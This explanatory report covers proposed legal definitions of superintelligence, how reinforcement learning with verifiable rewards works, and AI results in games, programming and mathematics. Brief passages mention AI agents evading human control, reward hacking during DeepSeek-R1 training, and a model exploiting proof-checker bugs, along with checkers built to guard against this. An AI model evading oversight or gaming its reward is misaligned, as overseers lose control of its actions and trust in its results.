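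Any definition based on performance also makes a ban on *development* hard to apply, because nobody can test a system before it exists. A company might learn that it had built a superintelligence only after committing the crime. The sponsors' pause would partly deal with this by stopping advanced projects before anyone had to measure them. After the pause, the agency would need a warning sign it could check during training, such as computing power or scores on partly trained versions.

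The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, has a stricter definition. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories call for a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably. Sanders cites the Statement in the findings of his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), drafted in March to halt the construction of data centres.

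"All humans" sets the standard at the best person in each field, and "essentially all" allows a few exceptions. "Significantly" is as vague as Bostrom's adverbs. That vagueness does little harm in a statement people sign to show support, but it would matter in a statute. A court would also have to decide what counts as a scientific consensus, and how many scientists can disagree before there isn't one.

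### Whether a leading model of late 2026 would qualify

The table applies each wording to a leading general assistant of late 2026, with the tools its developer supplies.

| Wording | Human standard | Task set | Coverage | Margin | Would the model qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus question | best in each field | anything people could do in 2021, including physical tasks | all | none | no |
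| AI Futures Project, TED-AI | top experts | cognitive tasks | virtually all | none | no |
| AI Futures Project, ASI | best humans | cognitive tasks | virtually all | twice the gap between the best and the median professional | no |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 90th-percentile professionals | mainly non-physical occupations | every one | any lead | no |
| Statement on Superintelligence | all humans | cognitive tasks | essentially all | "significantly" | no |
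| S. 2938 | "human", unspecified | domains | most | none | unclear |
| Sanders–Casar summary | "human", unspecified | domains or tasks | "a broad range" | none | probably yes |
| Sanders–Casar press release | "human intelligence" | unspecified | unspecified | must "surpass" | unclear |

Sport alone is enough to make the model fail the Metaculus test. AI research is a useful check for the purely intellectual standards, because it is mainly non-physical work and AI companies have a strong incentive to automate it. In the typical simulation that Lifland and colleagues ran to match METR's estimate, the AI of September 2026 chose research directions about as well as a median researcher. That is below the 90th percentile, so the model fails the panel's test, which requires it to win in every occupation. A model could be weak in one field and still meet TED-AI or the Statement, since both allow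 exceptions. But the best professional forecaster was still ahead of the bots in the summer of 2026, and Genewein and colleagues judged that current models aren't general enough even for AGI. A model that fails TED-AI also fails the group's ASI, which has the further requirement of a large margin.

Under S. 2938, the answer depends on which "human" the model is compared with. The model probably matches a median adult across most intellectual domains, but not a specialist in each. It can work for long periods without supervision, as OpenAI's agents showed in July. Those agents evaded human control without modifying themselves, but the bill requires only the potential for self-modification. A model that can write training code arguably has that potential. Either finding would change little for the developer, whose duties depend on the $10^{26}$ operations.

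The first condition in the Sanders–Casar summary is easier to meet. In 2025 GPT-5 matched a well-educated adult in reading, writing and mathematics. Models have since improved and can program, translate and summarise legal documents better than most people. Most readers would call that a broad range. A defendant could argue that "human" should mean an expert in each field, and might well persuade a court. If the court disagreed, the agency would first have to supervise the destruction of assistants that millions of people use at work.

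## How reinforcement learning with automatic checking works

The leading models of late 2026 do not meet the stricter definitions of superintelligence. One proposed way to meet them is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes its own solutions, and training makes the ones that pass the check more likely.

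### One round of training

A round of training starts with a problem, such as a competition question whose answer is a whole number. The model writes several answers, each with its own reasoning, which differ because it chooses each token partly at random. A verifier then gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training software compares each answer's reward with the others', adjusts the model and moves on to the next problem.

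An answer's *advantage* is the measure of how it did compared with the others. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, a report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, calculate it with a rule named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO):

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433=+1.73$ and each wrong one has $(0-0.25)/0.433=-0.58$. If only one of the eight were right, its advantage would be +2.65. The rarer result therefore gets the larger advantage in absolute value.

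The training software then changes the model's parameters, $\theta$, in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\bigl[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid q)\bigr]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a\mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to question $q$. The gradient on the right is the change in parameters that raises this probability fastest. An advantage of +1.73 means a step in that direction, and −0.58 means a smaller step away from it. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a right answer contains a pointless detour, the detour becomes more likely too. Over thousands of problems this mostly evens out, because pointless detours turn up in wrong answers at least as often.

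GRPO also limits how much the model can change at once. It gives no further credit for raising a token's probability after that probability has risen by a set proportion, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. Guo and colleagues replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over a long training run.

An older method, PPO, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward from a partly written answer. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. Guo and colleagues found that on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly caught up after careful tuning, so the main benefit of GRPO is probably convenience.

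### Why problems must be at the edge of the model's ability

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. Generating more answers doesn't help unless at least one is right. The model also learns nothing if all eight answers are right, because the rewards are again equal.

With 16 answers per problem, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of getting at least one right. At a success rate of 1% the chance is 15%, and at one in 10,000 it is only about one in 600. On easy problems, the model needs at least one wrong answer to learn from, and the same figures apply to its failure rate.

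The strength of the signal also depends on how hard the problem is. If a share $p$ of the answers are right, the average absolute advantage is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 1 when half the answers are right, 0.87 for a quarter and 0.66 for an eighth. To remain useful, a set of problems therefore has to get harder as the model improves.

### What each kind of verifier can confirm

The simplest verifier compares the model's final answer with a stored one. It checks the result but not the reasoning, which is why Guo and colleagues left proofs out of their 26,000 mathematics problems. The check is weaker still for multiple-choice questions, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful derivation. The DeepSeek training data included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options, and random guessing gets between an eighth and a quarter of such questions right. *Scaling Large Reasoning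 Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the verifier can also reject a right answer in an unexpected format.

For software, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A program that passes works on those inputs but may still fail on others. Good tests can take a lot of work to produce. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming-contest problems whose original tests were not public, and had an older model write code to generate new tests. The team threw out tests that gave wrong results for solutions known to be correct, then kept a selection of the rest that caught solutions known to be wrong.

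A proof checker such as Lean gives much stronger evidence. It checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so if it accepts the proof, the formal statement is true given the axioms. But someone has to translate the original theorem into that language, and the checker can't verify the translation. If a mistake turns a claim about all primes above 2 into a claim about all primes below 2, the proof is trivial, because there are no such primes. Yang and colleagues add that a timeout does not show that a statement is false.

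In a game, the rules determine who won. But a win shows only that the system beat that opponent, so training on wins can leave weaknesses like KataGo's. The system also receives only one reward, at the end of the game, so it is hard to tell which of two hundred moves were good.

None of these verifiers can check whether a theorem is interesting or a program is worth writing. Where there is no exact verifier, developers often use language models, called model judges, to score the answers.

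### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and *Nature* published the research that September. The research was the first widely known public account of how much reinforcement learning with automatic checking could improve a language model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who calls the model "quite influential".

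The team began with a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned to predict text but had no further training as an assistant. They trained it into R1-Zero without giving it any worked solutions. The reward gave equal weight to getting the right answer and to putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. The run took 512 graphics processors about 198 hours. At a rental price of $2 per processor-hour, that cost about $202,000, not including the cost of the original model.

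On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of its 64 answers to each question raised accuracy to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average contestant's, though the best contestants get every question right. On the hardest of five difficulty levels in another set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

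The model's answers also grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common as the model rechecked its work more often. "Wait" was rare until about step 4,000 and became frequent only after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues present this as a strategy that the model developed by itself. But they also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, which they say caused a jump in both length and accuracy. The late surge in self-correction may therefore be partly due to the higher limit.

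Memorisation could explain part of the AIME result, because the 2024 problems were public before the original model's training data ended in July 2024. The team removed passages that matched test questions, but acknowledges that this misses paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese national olympiad is better evidence because it took place after the cutoff. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary assistant built from the same original model.

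Bridgewater's *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) rules out memorisation more formally, though for a much smaller model. Researchers at the investment firm compressed everything the model had gained from RLVR into a few kilobytes. That is far too little space to store the answers to roughly half a million training problems, so a model that still does well must have learned something more general. They then calculated, with 95% confidence, a minimum accuracy for the compressed model on new problems of the same kind. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, this minimum was 9 to 51% above the original model's measured accuracy. The guarantee doesn't extend to other kinds of problem.

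R1-Zero was not a pleasant assistant. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and was poor at following general instructions. DeepSeek therefore built R1 from the original model in several stages, with these results:

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Chinese olympiad 2024 (%) | Codeforces programming rating | General requests, AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, for comparison | 39.2 | 43.2 | 1134 | 70.0 |
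| R1-Zero, a separate run | 77.9 | 88.1 | 1444 | 24.7 |
| R1 after copying a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0 | 58.0 | 1534 | 50.1 |
| R1 after RL on checkable problems | 74.0 | 73.9 | 1687 | 55.8 |
| R1 after retraining on 800,000 selected answers | 78.1 | 77.3 | 1746 | 62.1 |
| Final R1, after more RL | 79.8 | 78.8 | 2029 | 87.6 |

Most of the improvement on general requests came in the last stage, which added rewards from model judges for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used those rewards for only 400 steps, because longer training led to reward hacking. The final R1 is much better than R1-Zero at programming and conversation, but it is nearly ten points worse on the Chinese olympiad. Making the reasoning readable may have reduced the model's mathematical ability.

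R1 improved much less on real software projects. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in existing programs, it scored 49.2%, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little RL on such tasks because the tests take so long to run. A verifier has to be fast as well as accurate, since training may run it millions of times.

All these scores are now of historical interest, because the perfect Olympiad scores of July 2026 came in a much harder contest than the AIME.

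### Repeating the process

Training on a fixed set of problems eventually stops working, because the model solves nearly all the problems within its reach and never solves the rest. Adding harder problems can help, but people have to write them, and fewer people can write hard enough ones as the model improves.

Another remedy is to train the next model on the current model's best answers. DeepSeek produced about 600,000 of the 800,000 answers in the table by having the partly trained R1 answer each reasoning problem several times and keeping only the right answers. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. A model that is right a quarter of the time can therefore produce training data in which nearly every final answer is right, and the next model starts by learning to imitate those answers rather than its predecessor's typical ones.

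A better starting model can also solve harder problems. If copying raises the success rate on some problem from 1% to 10%, the chance that a group of 16 answers contains a right one goes from 15% to 81%. But problems that the earlier model never solved add nothing to the new data, so the next model has to make progress on them through RL. DeepSeek also used the 800,000 answers to train six smaller models, which is called distillation. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems are already creating better training data for their successors.

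### Problems the model sets itself

A model can also write its own problems. AlphaZero had already learned board games by playing against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) applied a similar idea to a language model that acts as both *proposer* and *solver* of problems.

Each problem consists of a short Python program, an input, and the output that the program gives for it. The proposer writes the program and the input, and Python runs them to find the output. The solver then has to work out a missing part from the others, by predicting the output, finding an input that would produce a given output, or writing a program that fits several examples. Python checks the answer by running the program. When the solver writes the program, Python tests it on examples that the solver hasn't seen, so a program that merely lists the known answers fails.

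Before a problem enters training, the program has to run without errors, avoid certain risky functions and give the same output when run twice. *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper on this kind of self-play, calls such a filter a "data gate", separate from the reward.

The proposer needs a reward that steers it away from problems that are trivial or impossible. If the solver gets a share $s$ of its attempts right, the proposer receives

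$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under this rule, the proposer's expected reward is highest for problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. Harder problems bring a larger reward if the solver succeeds at least once: one success in eight attempts gives 0.875, while four successes give 0.5. But the solver usually fails a very hard problem all eight times, and then the proposer gets nothing. If the solver's true success rate is $p$, the proposer's expected reward with eight attempts is $(1-p)-(1-p)^8$, which is highest when $p$ is about 0.26.

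Zhao and colleagues started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in programming, and its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected, scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though every training problem was about Python. On the 2024 AIME, the model's correct answers rose from two to six out of 30.

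Larger models gained more overall: 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for the 7-billion one and 13.2 for a 14-billion one. The choice of starting model mattered too. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved only from 16.0 to 19.2, slightly below the 20.5 it reached when trained on human-selected problems. "Zero" refers only to the data used in the RL stage, since all these models had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code.

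Several systems from 2026 change parts of this design. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses separate models for the proposer and solver, and requires the proposer to write problems relevant to a given target problem. The solver learns only from right answers, and only on problems it solves at most half the time. In the earlier example with two right answers out of eight, this rule would make the two right answers more likely and ignore the six wrong ones. If five of the eight were right, it would skip the problem.

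A problem's difficulty is only a rough guide to whether it is worth practising. Multiplying long numbers without a calculator is hard for a language model, but getting better at it may not help with much else. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore rewards the proposer based on the direction in which a problem changes the solver. It uses Python to check programming problems and Lean to check proofs.

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) extends the idea to optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest way to schedule deliveries. A model writes a problem in ordinary language, a mathematical version of it, and code to solve it. The same model then has to reconstruct the mathematics and code from the description alone. This task is closer to office work than predicting the output of a Python program, but it has the same translation problem as formal proofs. If the description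 leaves out a constraint that is in the code, the model can interpret the description correctly and still have its answer marked wrong.

### How much human input remains

Yang and colleagues sort these methods along two axes. The *reward* axis is who or what judges the answers, and the *experience* axis is who or what supplies the problems and the setting in which the model works on them. They combine the axes into five levels, from L0, where people provide a judgment or an answer for every problem, to L4, where the whole process adapts by itself.

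| Level | Source of the reward | Source of the problems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | a human answer or judgment for each problem | people | R1's mathematics training |
| L1 | a reusable judge that applies human criteria | people | R1's helpfulness training |
| L2 | the model's own confidence, or an outcome such as a proof check or a game result | mostly people | training with Lean on a fixed list of theorems |
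| L3 | as in L2 | generated or discovered during training | partly reached by Absolute Zero |
| L4 | adapts along with the model | adapts along with the model, as does the setting | no complete example |

R1's mathematics training is at the lowest level, even though a program did all the marking, because someone would have to supply an answer for each new problem. A proof checker is at L2 because it can check proofs of any number of new theorems without an answer key. Unit tests can fall at either level, depending on whether people write a new set for each problem.

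Yang and colleagues put Absolute Zero between L3 and L4. Its problems change as the model improves, but the Python environment stays the same, which limits what the model can practise. It can invent endless puzzles about programs, but it can't set itself a negotiation and find out how it went.

The ladder measures independence from people, not ability. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME with much of its training at L0, while the 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model scored 20%. R1 is almost a hundred times larger, so this isn't a fair test of the two methods, but it shows that a model can become good at math using problems and answers that people supply.

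## Where machines trained this way have passed the best humans

Machines trained by reinforcement learning with an exact automatic score first surpassed the best humans in board games. By late 2026, AI systems had also proved theorems that mathematicians had pursued for generations. But most of these systems also search when in use, trying many possibilities before choosing a move or an answer, and those built on language models start with an enormous amount of knowledge that people wrote down. Their success is therefore evidence for the training only to the extent that search and human knowledge can't explain it.

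### Games

AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned Go from random play, without any human games to copy. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability $p(a)$ for each move $a$, along with a forecast $v$ of the winner, between −1 and 1. Before each move, a search uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations, which gives improved move probabilities $\pi(a)$. At the end of the game, the rules supply the result $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

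$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

The squared term penalises bad forecasts of the winner. The sum trains the network to suggest immediately the moves it previously needed a search to find. The next search starts from those suggestions and usually improves on them, which keeps giving the network slightly stronger play than its own to learn from.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days. The ratings below are on DeepMind's own scale:

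| Program | Human games in training | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | yes | 3,144 | beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | yes | 3,739 | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4,858 | beat leading professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | no | 5,185 | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | no | 3,055 | rating only |

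AlphaGo Zero never played a human champion, but it defeated programs that had beaten champions, so it is almost certainly stronger than the best humans, at least when they play normally.

These results nearly rule out human knowledge as the explanation. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate professional games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was playing better than it within 24 hours. Search is harder to rule out. Without it, the finished network's rating is 2,130 points lower, and it would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. That rating is slightly below that of the version that beat the European champion, so the network alone was probably not better than the best humans.

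AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to three games. *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the strongest chess program, after four hours of training. That figure somewhat understates the computing involved, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games at once. In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, a lead of only about 50 Elo points, but Stockfish was already far beyond any human player. AlphaZero also examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so more of its strength came from what the network had learned.

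OpenAI Five is better evidence about reinforcement learning alone, because it used neither human games nor search. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0 at a restricted version of Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program trained for ten months, mostly against copies of itself. The public then played more than 7,000 games against it and lost 99.4% of them. OpenAI's staff helped the program by designing extra rewards for things like collecting gold and by limiting the game to 17 of its more than 100 characters. The program also read the state of the game directly instead of watching a screen.

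### Formal proof and the Mathematical Olympiad

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a program that treats proving a theorem rather like playing Go. Each move is one step of a proof in Lean, a proof checker. Lean either rejects the step or shows what is left to prove, and the program wins when nothing is left.

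A theorem prover needs new theorems to practice on, whereas a Go program can always play another game. To supply them, the AlphaProof team had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into around 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, but the errors did limited harm because a mistranslated problem is usually still a definite statement. AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove it, and Lean could check the attempt just as strictly.

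For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains while working on them. It generates many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and practises on those until it can prove the original. On a set of past Olympiad problems, it proved about a third with two minutes of work on one chip per problem, and about 44% with twelve hours. With training on variants and hundreds of chip-days per problem, it reached about 58%. Whether to call this last step "search" or "training" is partly a choice of terms, since the network changes while it works on the problem.

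At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal and below the best contestant, who got full marks. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof had learned from human proofs before its reinforcement learning began.

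At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold, within the students' time limit. They wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, which people had to mark. Five students did better, with perfect scores. Google DeepMind said that it had used new reinforcement-learning techniques, given the model a collection of good human solutions with some general hints, and let it explore several lines of reasoning at once. It did not publish how many points each of these added. The perfect scores by AI systems in July 2026 match those of the best students.

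### Programming contests

Contest programs are easy to verify because the organisers run each one on hidden tests. At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, teams of three students had five hours to solve 12 problems, and the best team solved 11. OpenAI's system solved all 12 under the same time limit, and a Google DeepMind system solved 10. GPT-5 produced 11 of OpenAI's correct answers, and an unreleased model solved the remaining problem on its ninth submission.

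OpenAI said it hadn't trained the models specifically for this contest. But they had learned from a great deal of human code, and they could generate several candidate programs before choosing one to submit. The whole system beat the best student team, but it's unclear from this result how much of the lead came from reinforcement learning.

In other programming contests, entrants compete for the highest score on problems that have no perfect answer. In July 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat an OpenAI system in a ten-hour final of this kind, run by the contest site AtCoder in Tokyo. That December, an agent from the company Sakana AI came first against roughly 800 people in one of AtCoder's shorter open contests. Sakana AI had not trained a model for the task. Its agent used other companies' language models, which were already good at programming, to search for better solutions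 by writing, testing and revising programs during the contest.

### Searching for better algorithms

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) uses search on a larger scale. It starts with a working program and another program that scores it. A language model proposes changes to the code, the scorer runs each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. The language model may have had reinforcement learning beforehand, but it doesn't change during this process, so AlphaEvolve's own progress comes entirely from search.

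Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing in modern AI. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices, or grids of numbers, takes 64 multiplications by the schoolbook method and 49 by Volker Strassen's 1969 method. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. The human standard here is the best published answer, which is more demanding for a problem with a long history than for one that only a few people have worked on.

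*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to AlphaEvolve that changes the model, using reinforcement learning on the single problem being solved. Both systems worked on a problem that Paul Erdős posed about the differences between two sets of whole numbers. A lower bound on the unavoidable overlap is hard to find, and researchers compete to reduce the upper bound. The best human bound was 0.380927. AlphaEvolve reached 0.380924, and the successor reached 0.380876, a further improvement 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. This suggests that training during the search can help, although the two systems used different models and budgets, so the comparison isn't controlled.

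### Hundreds of theorems from one model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an unreleased general model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from roughly 4,000 problems attempted. If each family answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of these open research questions. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The announcement covers computing, attempts and reasoning summaries, but not how OpenAI trained the model.

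OpenAI supplied Lean code for fewer than half the manuscripts. Even with Lean code, the theorem in the code must match the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how the two can differ. The theorem says that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Lean's standard type of natural numbers includes zero, so someone who uses it to state the theorem will include zero by accident, and the statement will be false because $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean would accept the statement as well formed but would never accept a proof of it.

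A reader can spot that mistake without advanced mathematics, but some statements are harder to check because they rest on thousands of lines of definitions. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. One paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. A sign error led to the retraction of three other papers, none of which had Lean code.

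OpenAI's model sometimes produced proofs that contradicted what most experts believed. Computer scientists had based hundreds of papers on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a standard kind of logic puzzle takes exponentially more time to solve as it gets bigger. The model disproved the hypothesis on 16 October, and the Lean version of the proof was ready the next day, according to 张's *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (2026).

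The matrix multiplication result was a similar surprise. For large $n$-by-$n$ matrices, the schoolbook method takes about $n^3$ operations. Repeated use of AlphaEvolve's 48-step rule would bring this to about $n^{2.79}$, and decades of human work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. Many researchers expected it to fall to 2, meaning that multiplying matrices would cost hardly more than writing them down. In October OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4, or 2.25. In November it announced a proof that no method can do better. 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026) gives the bound, which the paper states for every $n\ge 2$:

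$$\text{multiplications and divisions needed}\;\ge\;\left\lceil \tfrac{1}{2}\,n^{9/4}\right\rceil$$

The count leaves out additions and multiplication by fixed numbers. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the bound is about 2.8 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method. The result applies to an idealised computer and won't make existing chips faster. Lean has checked the exponent, though Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, says that only part of the 111-page paper has been machine-checked.

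A model can't have copied these answers from human text, because most of that text contradicted them. It could still have learned the methods from that text, so human knowledge may be part of the explanation even when the conclusion is entirely new.

### Aaronson–Ambainis and Yang–Mills

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies, roughly, that on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved it in early November 2026. Its research system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026). Lean has certified the proof, and Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers behind the conjecture, wrote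 that month that human experts have also gone through it and understood it. The system had days to search, and these accounts don't separate the effect of that search from the effect of the model's training.

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry forces such as the one holding atomic nuclei together. Physicists have used it successfully for decades without a proof that its equations define a consistent theory in four dimensions. Winning a million-dollar Millennium Prize requires that proof and a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", a minimum energy for its particles. OpenAI's model settled the first part, but the mass gap was still open in late November.

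张 reports that the model wrote its prose proof on 9 September and that the formal check finished on 16 October. Lean therefore checked a complete argument after the model had written it, whereas in AlphaProof it scored attempts throughout training and search. OpenAI may also have used Lean to train the model, but the published dates can't show whether it did.

A committee of five physicists and mathematicians then spent several weeks checking whether the result's Lean definitions matched those normally used in their fields (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). In its statement of 25 November, the committee reports that not all of them matched well enough, and that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.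 It also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction. That finding is direct evidence that human knowledge contributed to the proof, although it doesn't show how much.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that controls how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) estimates that this is more Lean code than people have ever written. Prose versions ran to over 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), which would take a referee 34 years to read at 20 pages a day.

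The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the checker and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof in a day. Their paper *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the checks. The formal statement was already in the library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the library's exact statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted every step.

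Two of those checkers exist partly because of worries about AI. A system under pressure to produce a proof might find a bug in Lean and exploit it, a form of reward hacking. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, the programmer who built one of the two checkers, calls the worry theoretical and has not seen an AI agent try this without being asked. But AI had become very good at finding such bugs, and people found several in 2026. Breitner's checker comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is sound.

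The Riemann proof is a complicated test of machine ability because an expert, Alpöge, worked on it too. He chose the line of attack, which adapts an older argument for a simpler version of the problem, and Claude did much of the technical work near the end. Torres, citing Quanta Magazine, writes that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Quanta also quotes a number theorist who sees most of the number theory of the past 50 years in the argument. Alpöge and Claude together surpassed every mathematician who had tried the problem, but nobody knows whether Claude would have done so alone.

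Success on famous problems can also reflect selection, since AI companies announce the ones their models solve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that selection doesn't explain this proof, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. This is a strong argument that mathematical ability has jumped, but it provides less evidence about which ingredient caused the jump.

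### What the training itself has achieved

| Result | Did it pass the best humans? | What judged the attempts | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | yes, in a restricted game | the game, plus rewards that people designed | direct access to game data |
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | yes, judging by matches with other programs | rules of the game | search in training and in play |
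| AlphaProof, 2024 Olympiad | no | Lean | search, human proofs, hand translation |
| OpenAI, 2025 programming finals | yes, student teams | hidden tests | human text and code, repeated attempts |
| AlphaEvolve | yes, on some problems | a scoring program | search with an unchanging model |
| OpenAI's results of autumn 2026 | yes, on problems the field had left open | Lean for some, human experts | human mathematics; OpenAI has not disclosed the training |
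| Aaronson–Ambainis | yes | Lean, then human experts | human mathematics, a run of several days |
| Riemann hypothesis | yes, with an expert | Lean | human mathematics, months of expert guidance |

OpenAI Five best isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, and AlphaGo Zero isolates the effect of learning without human examples, but both systems only played games. No result in mathematics or programming isolates the effect of this training, because every system there began with human text and most could make many attempts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero still provides the cleanest measurement for a language model. Its score on a school competition rose substantially but didn't pass those of the best contestants.

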